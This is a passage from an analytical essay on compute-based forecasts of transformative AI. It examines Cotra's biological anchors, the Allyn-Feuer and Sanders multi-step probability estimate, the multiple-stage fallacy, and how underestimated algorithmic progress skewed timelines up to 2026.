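If every anchor had a spread of 3 OOM (an invented figure, and too low for the lifetime and evolution anchors), the total spread would be √(3² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.6 OOM. Treating the six anchors as independent measurements, each with a spread of 3.5 OOM, would give their weighted average a spread of 1.6 OOM, which is far too narrow.

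### Averaging FLOP instead of orders of magnitude

The anchors balance only because the calculation averages their logarithms. Averaging the FLOP figures themselves, with the same weights, gives about 1e40, and the evolution anchor accounts for 99.8% of that total. The lifetime anchor could be 1e28 FLOP or zero without visibly changing the result, because no low figure can offset the evolution anchor's 1e41. Dropping the evolution anchor would cut this average by almost 3 OOM, to about 2e37.

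Both averages are valid arithmetic, but they are useful for different purposes. The plain average gives the expected bill for the training run, about $1e23 at 2020 prices, which would matter to somebody who had promised to pay whatever it cost. A forecaster who wants a date should average in orders of magnitude (OOM), because each OOM delays the date by a similar amount.

The median is the same whether one counts in FLOP or in OOM, so using it avoids having to choose between them. In Cotra's mixture, 35% of the weight is on anchors below the medium-horizon estimate, 30% is on that estimate, and 35% is above it, counting "none" as above. This split is approximate because the distributions overlap, but it puts the mixture's median close to the medium-horizon estimate.

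The median also hardly depends on how extreme the highest and lowest anchors are. Replacing the evolution anchor's 1e41 FLOP with 1e60, the highest figure that Ahuja and Schmidt listed, would raise the average order of magnitude from 34.6 to 36.7, but the median would barely change because the evolution anchor was already above it.

### Why the anchors balance

Part of the symmetry comes from how Cotra built the estimates. Her three horizon bands are equally wide, so the short- and long-horizon estimates were bound to fall at similar distances on either side of the medium one. The lifetime and evolution anchors are also equally far from the middle, but only because she raised the first by about 4 orders of magnitude and did not adjust the second.

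Different choices about those two anchors would not have changed the average much, mainly because both have little weight. Using the raw lifetime figure of 1e24 and taking 4 OOM off the evolution figure would both have lowered the average, but together by only about 0.7 OOM, or less than two years.

Changing the weights can matter far more. Cotra put an 80% chance on the long-horizon estimate, or less compute than that, being enough, but wrote that she could see how someone might put it closer to one third. Suppose such a person kept her 90% chance that the evolution estimate or less would be enough, and divided the one third among the other five anchors in her proportions. Evolution would then have a weight of 57%, and the average would be 38.3 OOM, almost 4 OOM above Cotra's. That would delay the forecast by more than nine years.

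Averaging also does not reduce an error that the anchors share. If Carlsmith's figure for the brain's computing speed were 1 OOM too low, the lifetime and genome estimates would both be 1 OOM too low, and the three neural network estimates would be 1.8 OOM too low because model size enters them twice. The average would be about 1.5 OOM too low, a larger error than the original.

### Does the balance support the forecast?

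In 2026, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the oddity of some anchors had not mattered much. He argued that the "highest and lowest anchors cancel out" and that the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, is near the average. In his view, removing all the others would barely change the model's estimates.

The rounded medians support the claim that high and low anchors offset each other in the central estimate. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would move that estimate by less than 0.1 OOM, or about two months. It would have a larger effect on the chances of very early and very late dates, because it would remove the 3.5 OOM of spread between anchors and the 10% chance that none of them is enough.

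Alexander also argued that the choice of horizon matters little when the forecast has to span twelve orders of magnitude. This argument is less convincing, because the short- and long-horizon estimates are seven orders of magnitude apart, more than half of that range.

He was unsure what to conclude from the balance. Perhaps the method had worked as intended, by trying many anchors and weighting the plausible ones more heavily, "or maybe it was just good luck".

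One critic on an online forum replied with a comparison he admitted was ridiculous. In it, a government's chief economist forecasts growth of 2.5% next year, with a typical error of one percentage point. But the low end is −100%, because Christ may return and free everyone from work, and the high end is +10,000,000%, because aliens may arrive and share their technology. Even if the economist explained that these possibilities cancel out, the prime minister would seriously doubt the sensible-looking part in the middle.

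The critic argued that averaging several possibilities is reasonable only if the process that produced them is sound. He thought the evolution anchor showed that Cotra's process was unsound, because more than 90% of the anchor's computation came from nematodes, whose nervous systems he considered irrelevant to how humans evolved.

The comparison with the Second Coming is unfair to the evolution anchor. Cotra included the anchor for people who doubt modern training methods, and using nematodes as a stand-in for our small ancestors is crude but not absurd. She also gave the anchor only 10% weight, and the economist has no comparable reason to give the Second Coming that much.

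The critic is right, though, that the balance is not evidence for the central estimate. Cotra chose the weights, and she gave the largest one to the medium-horizon estimate because she already thought it the most likely. Two strange estimates on opposite sides of 3e34 FLOP would offset each other just as well if the true requirement were 1e30. Alexander answered people who dismissed the forecast because of the nematodes by showing that the odd anchors did not spoil the central estimate. His admission about luck suggests he knew he had not shown that the estimate was right.

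Only direct evidence could support the medium-horizon estimate, and Alexander's own discussion of horizons partly undermines it. He relied on measurements by METR, a research group that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take a person. By early 2026, AI systems were completing tasks that take people hours and approaching those that take a full day, so he ruled out the short-horizon anchor. He also thought horizons of years were unlikely, and cited a guess that AI could seriously improve itself once its horizon reached a few weeks to a few months. In Cotra's formula, a horizon of one month would raise the medium-horizon estimate by about 2 OOM, or roughly five years. Alexander's evidence therefore suggests a somewhat longer horizon than the medium-horizon anchor he called most plausible.

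METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's measure concerns feedback during training. A model can learn to complete long tasks from feedback on shorter stretches, as OpenAI's Dota program did. Success on day-long tasks therefore does not rule out the short-horizon estimate, and might support it.

Jacob Cannell, commenting on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, complained that Cotra's model spreads probability over many anchors, most of them poorly grounded in engineering. Readers could set their own weights, but he expected most to look only at the default median, which the extreme anchors affect least.

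Forecasters can also use the extreme anchors as bounds instead of averaging them. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful for setting limits. A forecaster might treat the evolution anchor as a rough ceiling, with Cotra's 90% as the probability that the requirement is no higher. The anchor's accuracy then matters much more, because an error of 5 OOM in the evolution figure moves the ceiling by the full 5 OOM but moves the weighted average by less than 0.6 OOM.

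## What happens when most of the penalties point the same way?

Cotra's high and low anchors roughly balance, but other forecasters have found mostly reasons for delay. Ari Allyn-Feuer of the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders of OpenAI did so in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they took to be under $25 an hour. This definition is stricter than Cotra's, because AI could transform the economy before it could do nearly every job.

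They listed ten things that would all have to happen by 2043, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities. The last column below gives each probability in OOM, so a 10% chance is −1.

| Step | Chance | OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | −0.22 |
| AGI learns faster than humans | 40% | −0.40 |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | −0.80 |
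| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | −0.22 |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | −0.34 |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | −0.15 |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | −0.05 |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | −0.15 |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | −0.05 |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | −0.02 |
| All ten | 0.4% | −2.40 |

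Every number in the last column is negative. The largest, a third of the total, is for the running cost, which is itself a compute forecast with large adjustments.

### How the running cost was estimated

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from the brain, like Cotra, but put its computing speed at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s, far above Carlsmith's 1e15. Most of the gap comes from different estimates of how much computation each synapse does. Sanders put this at about a million FLOP per second per synapse, which gives the higher range for a brain with 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. Carlsmith allowed at most 100 FLOP per firing and about one firing a second.

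The figure was high partly because an artificial network needs a lot of computation to imitate a single neuron closely, and partly because they thought the elaborate molecular machinery inside neurons might be doing useful computation. They also assumed that neurons can fire up to 100 times a second.

Sanders later said he could easily be persuaded to lower his estimate somewhat. A neuron's top firing rate overstates how much information it sends, and correcting for that might lower the estimate by 1 OOM. A smaller network might also imitate a neuron just as well. He added that imitation is inefficient in both directions, since it probably takes many synapses to imitate one artificial neuron. This seems to me his most damaging concession, because it means the compute needed to imitate a neuron is a poor measure of how much useful work the neuron does.

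The rest of the estimate has three parts:

- There is an 80% chance that the AI's needs lie within 4 OOM of the brain's.
- Hardware is about 5 OOM less cost-efficient than it would have to be to match a brain for $25 an hour. At 2023 prices, they calculated, 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.
- Hardware improves by at most about 2 OOM by 2043.

That leaves a shortfall of 5 − 2 = 3 orders of magnitude, so an AGI would be cheap enough only if it needed at most a thousandth of the computation attributed to a brain.

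### Turning a shortfall into a probability

The chance of closing a shortfall depends on how it compares with the spread. The reconstruction below uses a bell curve, which is simpler than the method in the paper. An 80% interval extends 1.28 spreads on either side of the centre, so 4 OOM on either side implies

spread = 4 / 1.28 ≈ 3.1 OOM

shortfall / spread = 3 / 3.1 ≈ 0.96

The chance that an AGI needs little enough compute is about 17%, the share of a bell curve's area that lies more than 0.96 standard deviations below the centre. This is close to the published 16%.

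Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached their figure by assigning a probability to each possibility in a ten-by-five grid. Their table gives a 20% chance that AGI needs a thousandth of the brain's compute or less, while their text gives 30%. The curve gives 17%, which is closer to the table. Sanders also said lowering the brain estimate by 1 or 2 OOM would add 10 to 20 percentage points to this step. In the reconstruction, those changes add 9 and 21 points, respectively, so the curve seems to approximate the grid well.

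The next table changes one or two inputs at a time. The last column multiplies the result by the other nine probabilities, unchanged.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Spread (OOM) | Chance of a low enough running cost | Chance of all ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3e20 | 3.1 | 17% | 0.4% |
| 3e20 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| 3e20 | 5 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 3e18 | 3.1 | 37% | 0.9% |
| 1e15 | 3.1 | 79% | 2.0% |
| 1e15 | 1 | 99% | 2.5% |

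Using Carlsmith's figure for the brain turns the 3 OOM shortfall into a 2.5 OOM surplus, and the step goes from unlikely to likely. The width of the error bar matters nearly as much. A forecaster who kept the high brain estimate but was sure of it to within about 1 OOM would call cheap AGI almost impossible. More uncertainty raises the estimated chance of success when the central estimate falls short of the target, and lowers it when the estimate clears the target.

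The final forecast is less sensitive to the dispute about the brain. Even if the running cost were certain to be low enough, the other nine steps would limit the total probability to 2.5%. That is about six times the original forecast, but still too low to make transformative AGI by 2043 likely in this framework.

### Is the brain estimate too high?

In a long public exchange with Sanders, one critic objected that the estimate fits badly with what AI can already do. If each synapse performs the equivalent of a million FLOP per second, matching the human visual system should take millions of times more compute than anyone has used. Yet AI had matched people on a range of visual tasks that researchers can score. Small networks could also make robots walk and grasp about as well as insects, though the estimate implies they should have been worse than a worm.

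The critic also made a physical argument. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3e-21 joules. If each FLOP erases 16 bits, then 1e20 FLOP/s takes at least 1e20 × 16 × 3e-21 ≈ 5 watts, a quarter of the brain's 20. At 1e21 FLOP/s the minimum is 48 watts, more than the whole brain uses. Sanders replied that a FLOP need not erase 16 bits, because a computer can multiply two numbers and keep one of them along with the product, which loses no information. This is a fair reply, and the limit doesn't rule out the estimate. But the top of the range can be right only if the brain operates very close to the limit or avoids most of the erasing.

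Self-driving cars offer a rough test of brain-compute estimates. Sanders supposed that driving takes 1% of a brain, or 1e18 to 1e19 FLOP/s, and widened this to 1e14 to 1e23 to allow for uncertainty. The computers in self-driving cars ran at about 1e14, the bottom of that range. He didn't find this shocking, since the cars had taken more than a decade to get that far and still learned much more slowly than people. By Carlsmith's figure, 1% of a brain would be 1e13, 1 OOM less than the cars used. The comparison favours Carlsmith's lower figure, but only weakly, because it is a single case and the critic thought driving uses more than 1% of the brain.

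### What running costs looked like by 2026

At the 2023 prices in the paper, $25 an hour bought about 1e16 FLOP/s, which was 1 OOM more than Carlsmith's central figure. If he was right, an AGI as efficient as a brain would have been affordable to run in 2023, if anyone had known how to build one. An AI in the middle of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range, at about 3e20 FLOP/s, would have cost roughly $800,000 an hour. Even after the full 2 OOM of improvement they allowed by 2043, it would cost about $8,000 an hour.

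By early 2026, companies were selling access to AI systems that could complete the hours-long tasks METR measures. The buyers included ordinary businesses and individuals, few of whom would pay $60,000 for a day of programming. Some of these companies may have sold access below cost, but a subsidy could hardly account for a gap of several orders of magnitude. For this kind of work, then, the computation AI needed was far below the middle of the paper's range, in the low tail to which the paper gave a 20% probability.

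Anyone repeating the calculation in 2026 should start from a much lower estimate of the compute needed, and would get a much higher probability for the third step. But AI had not necessarily passed that step. The $25 limit applies to an AI that can do nearly all jobs, and the jobs that AI could not yet do may need more compute. The price of an hour of a system's time also doesn't include the cost of failed attempts or of people to check the results.

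### Why probabilities cannot offset each other

Multiplying probabilities differs from multiplying adjustments to a compute estimate, because adjustments can offset each other, as the +3 and −2 OOM mostly did in the running example. A probability can't exceed 1, so each extra step lowers the product or leaves it unchanged, and a high probability at one step can't make up for a low one at another.

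The critic illustrated this with five uncertain quantities, each equally likely to be above or below its average. Their sum has a 50% chance of being above its average, because a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. The chance that all five are above average is 1/2⁵, or about 3%. If AGI needs the sum to be high enough, someone who requires all five to be above average makes AGI look much harder to achieve than it is.

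Parts of the AGI problem do trade off in this way. A better algorithm can run on worse hardware, and a cleverer AI can work with clumsier robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for some of this within the third step, but for less of it between steps. The third step's range of compute needs includes algorithms far more efficient than a brain, as the critic acknowledged after a closer reading.

Errors in probabilities can still cancel, since a forecaster may set one step too high and another too low. But a guess of 90% can be too low by at most 0.05 OOM, while it can be too high by any amount. If the guesses share a bias, the errors add up. Ten steps that each have a true chance of 95% have a 60% chance of all happening, but a cautious forecaster who gives each one 80% will get 11%.

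### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and ends up with a tiny product, even for things that go on to happen. He blames three habits. People estimate each stage's probability as it looks today instead of assuming that every earlier stage has succeeded. They hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%. And they list stages as necessary when there are other routes to the same outcome.

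His main example is a 2015 article in which the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Even odds at each hurdle gave Trump a 1/64 chance, or less than 2%, but he won the nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, notes that by late March 2016 prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance. That implies roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention after that. The entry warns that people who have read about overconfidence are especially vulnerable to the fallacy, because such high probabilities sound overconfident to them.

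The multiplication is correct. The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A times the chance of B given A, and the rule extends to any number of steps. If two steps each have a 50% chance but always succeed or fail together, the second is certain once the first succeeds, so the chance of both is 50%, not 25%. But it is hard to imagine the earlier successes vividly enough to raise the later probabilities.

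Jeff Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, doubted that Yudkowsky had shown a general tendency. Yudkowsky had two examples, and the second, Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics works, can't be checked for a long time. Kaufman wanted more cases before deciding. He noted that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and do better that way than by guessing the total. This comparison is a little generous to AI forecasts, because they lack the measured rates a business can use, such as a rate for how often civilisations invent AGI.

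Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection, warning that any framework of ten multiplied probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds" and asking whether theirs was a trick. They replied that they had described the steps broadly enough to cover different routes to AGI and made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than the world does today, and would face a higher risk of war and regulation.

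They also applied the same framework to 2100 and got 41%. Ten steps can only multiply to 41% if they average about 91% each, so they were willing to use high probabilities when they thought the time was long enough. This is a good answer to the objection that the method always gives a tiny number, but it doesn't show that the numbers for 2043 were right.

Some of the probabilities were also not fully conditioned on the earlier steps. Another critic pointed out that the 30% chance of derailment by war rested heavily on Taiwan, where most advanced chips were made, even though the fifth step had already assumed a massive expansion of chip production. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the estimate might depend too much on where factories were at the time.

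The same critic objected that the last five steps are all surprises that slow AI down, and none that speed it up. If a depression can push AGI past 2043, an unexpected boom might bring it forward. He added three such surprises, each with an invented 5% chance of putting AGI back on schedule, and the forecast rose from 0.4% to about 14%. Sanders agreed that including such surprises was reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

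Five percent may well be too high. If AGI would otherwise arrive decades after 2043, as the first five steps suggest, a boom would have to bring it forward by decades, whereas a war could prevent a narrow success with a delay of only a year or two. But the forecast is so low that even a 1% chance of each of the three pleasant surprises would raise it to a little over 3%.

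## Which errors mattered once the forecasts could be checked?

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet say which of these forecast dates was closest. But researchers can now compare the compute-based forecasts' assumptions about spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress with several years of data. The largest error they have found is in the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had spent less time on than any other main part of her model.

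### From orders of magnitude to years

To turn a distance in OOM into a waiting time, divide it by the yearly growth of effective compute:

years = distance in OOM / growth in OOM per year

GPT-3 took about 1e23 FLOP to train in 2020. Cotra's medium-horizon estimate is about 11.5 orders of magnitude higher, close to the 12 that Alexander uses in Astral Codex Ten. Tom Davidson published an extended version of Cotra's model in 2023. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it actually grew 10.7x a year. The table also includes 2.5x, the rate implied by Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025.

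| Growth per year | OOM per year | Years to cross 12 OOM | Delay from a 3 OOM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 0.40 | 30 | 7.5 years |
| 3.6x | 0.56 | 22 | 5.4 years |
| 10.7x | 1.03 | 12 | 2.9 years |

A 22-year wait from 2020 ends in 2042, a decade before Cotra's median of 2052. The growth rate of 3.6x a year seems to describe only the early years of her forecast, before she expected spending to grow more slowly. At 2.5x a year, the wait is 30 years and ends in 2050, close to her median.

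An error in a growth rate gets bigger every year, whereas an error in a penalty shifts the date only once because the penalty is a fixed factor. Cotra and Davidson assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3x as efficient each year (0.11 OOM), while Epoch AI's figure is 3x (0.48 OOM). A forecast with the lower rate therefore falls another 0.36 OOM behind each year. The shortfall is 1.8 OOM after five years, exceeds the entire 3 OOM penalty on the lifetime anchor after a little over eight, and reaches 7.3 OOM after twenty.

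The division assumes steady growth, which can't last for ever. If spending grew 2.5x a year for ten years, budgets would be almost 10,000 times larger. John Crox, who compared these forecasts with data in 2025, thought physical compute could keep growing at its recent pace only until about 2030, because the next generation of data centres would then cost close to $1 trillion. If spending stopped growing at that point, while hardware improved 1.35x a year and algorithms 3x, effective compute would grow about 4x a year. A 3 OOM penalty would then delay the forecast by 4.9 years instead of 2.9. Growth could also speed up if AI systems took over part of the research.

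### Crox's report card

Davidson set his compute requirement in the same way as Cotra, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), and added a feedback loop in which AI that automates some AI research speeds up the rest. Alexander reports that this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared Davidson's inputs with data from Epoch AI, and most of his corrections apply to Cotra too:

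- Both forecasters were close on spending, which grew about 2.5x a year.
- They were also close on the price of compute. A dollar bought roughly 35% to 60% more each year.
- Neither included the length of training runs. A longer run uses more compute on the same chips.
- Both expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but the data showed 200%.

In Alexander's totals, effective compute was forecast to grow 3.6x a year, with algorithmic progress contributing 1.3x, so the forecast for physical compute was about 2.8x. Physical compute actually grew 3.6x a year. Correcting only physical compute would cut the time to cross 12 OOM from 22 years to 18. Correcting only algorithmic progress would cut it to 13, and correcting both would cut it to 12. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error in the growth rate, measured in OOM.

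The smaller errors went in the same direction, and this may not be a coincidence. Leaving out the length of training runs amounts to assuming it stays constant, so the forecast would be too slow if runs got longer. Spending, run length and the number of researchers are also likely to rise together when companies expect AI to be profitable, so a forecaster who underestimates the boom will probably set all three too low.

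Alexander says Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. In a RAND Corporation report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) likewise say that updated trend data moved the date from 2040 to about 2030. But Crox made two changes to the model, and only one was to the growth rates.

| Inputs | Date of full economic automation |
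|---|---|
| Davidson's originals, as Crox gives them | 2040 |
| New growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The second change lowered the requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, almost 4 OOM. Crox made it because he thought the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He admitted that this figure was hard to ground in data and thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. His headline date of 2030 is the mean of three scenarios, including one that already looks wrong, in which AI automates every task by the end of 2026.

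The growth rates, the only inputs anyone has checked, move the date to about 2034. The rest of the shift to 2030 depends on a new guess about how much compute is needed.

### A rate taken from image recognition

Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They took six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and retrained each until it performed as well as AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The best of the six needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, and the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

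Cotra lengthened the halving time to between two and three years. She reasoned that researchers could aim directly at the image benchmark, but nobody could measure progress towards a transformative model in the same way. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. An older study of six fields gave her some support, since Christiano read it as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months.

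These were sensible reasons for caution, but the adjustment went in the wrong direction. The study's figure, a halving every 16 months, is a gain of 1.7x a year, or 0.23 OOM, which is less than half of Epoch AI's 0.48. Using it unchanged would have removed only about 30% of Cotra's error.

The rest came from applying the study to a different kind of problem. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies by about an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found many of the available savings, while the most advanced models left much more room for improvement. Hernandez and Brown had found faster gains for some language and game-playing systems.

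The blogger nostalgebraist, an early critic, argued that Cotra's complicated model really depended on one or two parameters, chiefly the continued fall in the price of compute. He mentioned almost as an aside that the evidence for algorithmic progress was thin, and Alexander thinks algorithmic progress was the parameter that mattered.

### Growth rates without error bars

Marius Hobbhahn made a related criticism in 2022. He thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single, fixed values for the halving times of compute prices and algorithmic requirements, instead of distributions that could change over time.

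If a forecaster's estimate of algorithmic progress has a spread of 0.2 OOM a year and the true rate is constant, the resulting spread in effective compute is 1 OOM after five years and 4 OOM after twenty. The twenty-year spread is slightly larger than the 3.5 OOM spread between the medians of Cotra's six anchors, which received far more attention. If the errors in different years were independent, the square-root rule would give only 0.2 × √20 ≈ 0.9 OOM after twenty years. But a forecaster who misjudges a constant rate is wrong in the same direction every year, so the errors don't cancel.

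Cotra's model would have given early dates a higher probability if it had used wide distributions for these rates. Alexander notes that it actually gave less than a 10% chance of timelines as short as what he considered the current median in 2026.

Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. His best guess was that the compute needed halves every 1.3 to 1.6 years. Even that rate was too slow, because a gain of 3x a year means halving in less than eight months. His version of the model had a median of about 2036. Only one of his disagreements with Cotra pushed the date later: he expected hardware to improve more slowly. By the end of 2023 he thought he had probably been wrong about that, and his own median for AGI was 2030 or earlier.

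### Did reasoning models cause the speed-up?

The forum critic who compared Cotra's anchors to the Second Coming instead attributed the faster progress to test-time compute, the computation a model uses to work through a problem before it answers. He estimated that GPT-5 took at most about 1 OOM more training compute than GPT-4, whereas earlier generations of OpenAI's models had each gained about 2 OOM. If capabilities still rose quickly, something besides larger training runs must have contributed. He thought test-time compute was the kind of new method that Yudkowsky had predicted.

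There is good evidence that reasoning models, which use test-time compute heavily, sped up progress in AI capabilities. After OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, Denain and Barry examined four measures of capability in April 2026 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, driven by reasoning models.

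However, Cotra's rate was already too low before reasoning models arrived. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, cites a 2024 estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient in ten years. That is about 2.7x a year, close to the 3x in Crox's comparison. Because the estimate dates from 2024, reasoning models could have contributed little or nothing to that gain.

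Both explanations can be right, but for different years. Cotra underestimated the ordinary improvement in training methods throughout the period, and reasoning models probably added to the gap from late 2024. Crox left reasoning models out of his calculation but acknowledged that they might raise algorithmic progress to 10x a year or more. Another commenter expected their contribution to be limited, because running a model for long enough costs more than hiring a person.

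Whether this counts as a misjudged rate or a missing factor depends partly on the definition of algorithmic progress. If that includes better ways of using compute when a model answers, Cotra underestimated the rate by even more. If it covers only training, she left out a factor, as Moravec had done.

### How fast is algorithmic progress?

Several estimates support the 3x figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three: Epoch AI's halving time of eight months; a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic; and 3x a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025). Gundlach and colleagues derived the last estimate from prices. They found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5x to 10x a year, then got to 3x by looking only at open models, to reduce the effect of competition on prices, and dividing out the falling cost of hardware.

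Other methods give very different answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports gains of 4x to 8x a year, calculated from benchmark scores and training compute. The result depends partly on whether the calculation uses Meta's LLaMA or LLaMA 2 models to measure how much extra compute helps, and the widest 95% interval runs from 1x to 10x. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found gains of only 1.6x a year when data and model size stay fixed.

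The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk. It tracks the least training compute that any developer has used to reach a given level of capability. In the discussion under the analysis, its author responded to the objection that a few unusual models had inflated the result, noting that some capability levels without those models still showed gains of 16× to 26× a year.

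The next table shows what each rate would mean for a gap of 12 OOM if physical compute grew 3.6x a year.

| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | OOM per year | Years to cross 12 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's assumption | 1.3x | 0.11 | 18 |
| Training with fixed data and model size | 1.6x | 0.20 | 16 |
| Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | 0.23 | 15 |
| Falling prices of open models | 3x | 0.48 | 12 |
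| Benchmark scores and training compute | 4x to 8x | 0.60 to 0.90 | 8 to 10 |
| Catching up with earlier models | 60x | 1.76 | 5 |

A rate of 60x would have closed the gap by 2025. The gap didn't close, so either it is larger than 12 OOM or the rate doesn't apply to the most advanced models. The second explanation is probably at least partly right, because developers who are catching up know that a level is reachable and can learn from whoever reached it first. The lowest rates leave out improvements in data, which may be a large part of progress at the frontier. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what to measure, and forecasters have to choose the measure that matches the rest of their model.

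More fundamentally, the gain from better algorithms depends on how much compute a model uses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains at 2023 compute levels (in logarithms) to the shift from LSTMs, an older design for processing text, to Transformers, the design behind modern language models. Transformers have a much smaller advantage in small models. At 1e16 FLOP of training compute, algorithms might have improved only 20-fold in ten years, or about 1.35x a year, which is close to what Cotra assumed.

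The formula for effective compute treats physical compute and algorithmic progress as separate factors, but *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that growing compute may be driving much of what looks like algorithmic progress. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. If they are right, a slowdown in spending would slow both compute growth and algorithmic progress. Suppose spending stalled, hardware improved 1.35x a year and algorithms gained only 1.6x a year. A 3 OOM penalty would then add nine years to the forecast, three times as many as at the recent pace.

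### Where the forecasts stood in 2026

Newer compute-based models mostly don't base their estimates on brains or evolution. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, released in 2023, estimates the compute required from how language models improve with scale. With its default inputs, it gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Sarma and colleagues put the median on the public forecasting platform Metaculus at about 2033 in early 2026, using a definition of AGI that is easier to meet than many others. They also point out that no AGI forecasts have resolved, so there are none to test these methods against.

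The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has revised its model several times in 2026. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described new ways to estimate the effective compute needed to reach this milestone. They prefer the one that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

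A simplified version of the calculation uses Kokotajlo's estimates that uplift was 2x in August 2026, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

This replaces a guess about the brain with something researchers can observe, but the observations vary widely. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported 4x in a survey. The same calculation gives about 44 months when it starts from 1.04x and 13 months when it starts from 4x.

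By November the forecasters had found another error in a rate. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical pace, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

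They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for AI that could replace these researchers. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the new estimate, the median date was February 2027.

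If effective compute grows 1.7 times faster than its earlier rate of 1.03 OOM a year, a 3 OOM penalty delays the forecast by only about 1.7 years. But METR's estimate concerns a single company, and an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3x to 3x would not have surprised METR. Lifland and colleagues could not determine why their model had missed the change, and called their analysis of the error highly preliminary.

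## How should such an estimate be reported to readers?

Cotra published nearly all of her working in four long documents, with spreadsheets and code. She called the report a work in progress and asked people not to share it widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as posting key graphics on social media. The median date spread anyway. In 2022, Alexander summarised the report on Astral Codex Ten with three dates and their probabilities. In a follow-up there four years later, he gave the report's "headline prediction" as an AGI timeline centred on the 2050s, and judged that this no longer seemed plausible.

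The shorter version leaves out how wide the distribution is and the difference between affording the compute and having transformative AI. Cotra expected the model to overstate the chances of transformative AI for years as early as 2025 and to understate them for years as late as 2075.

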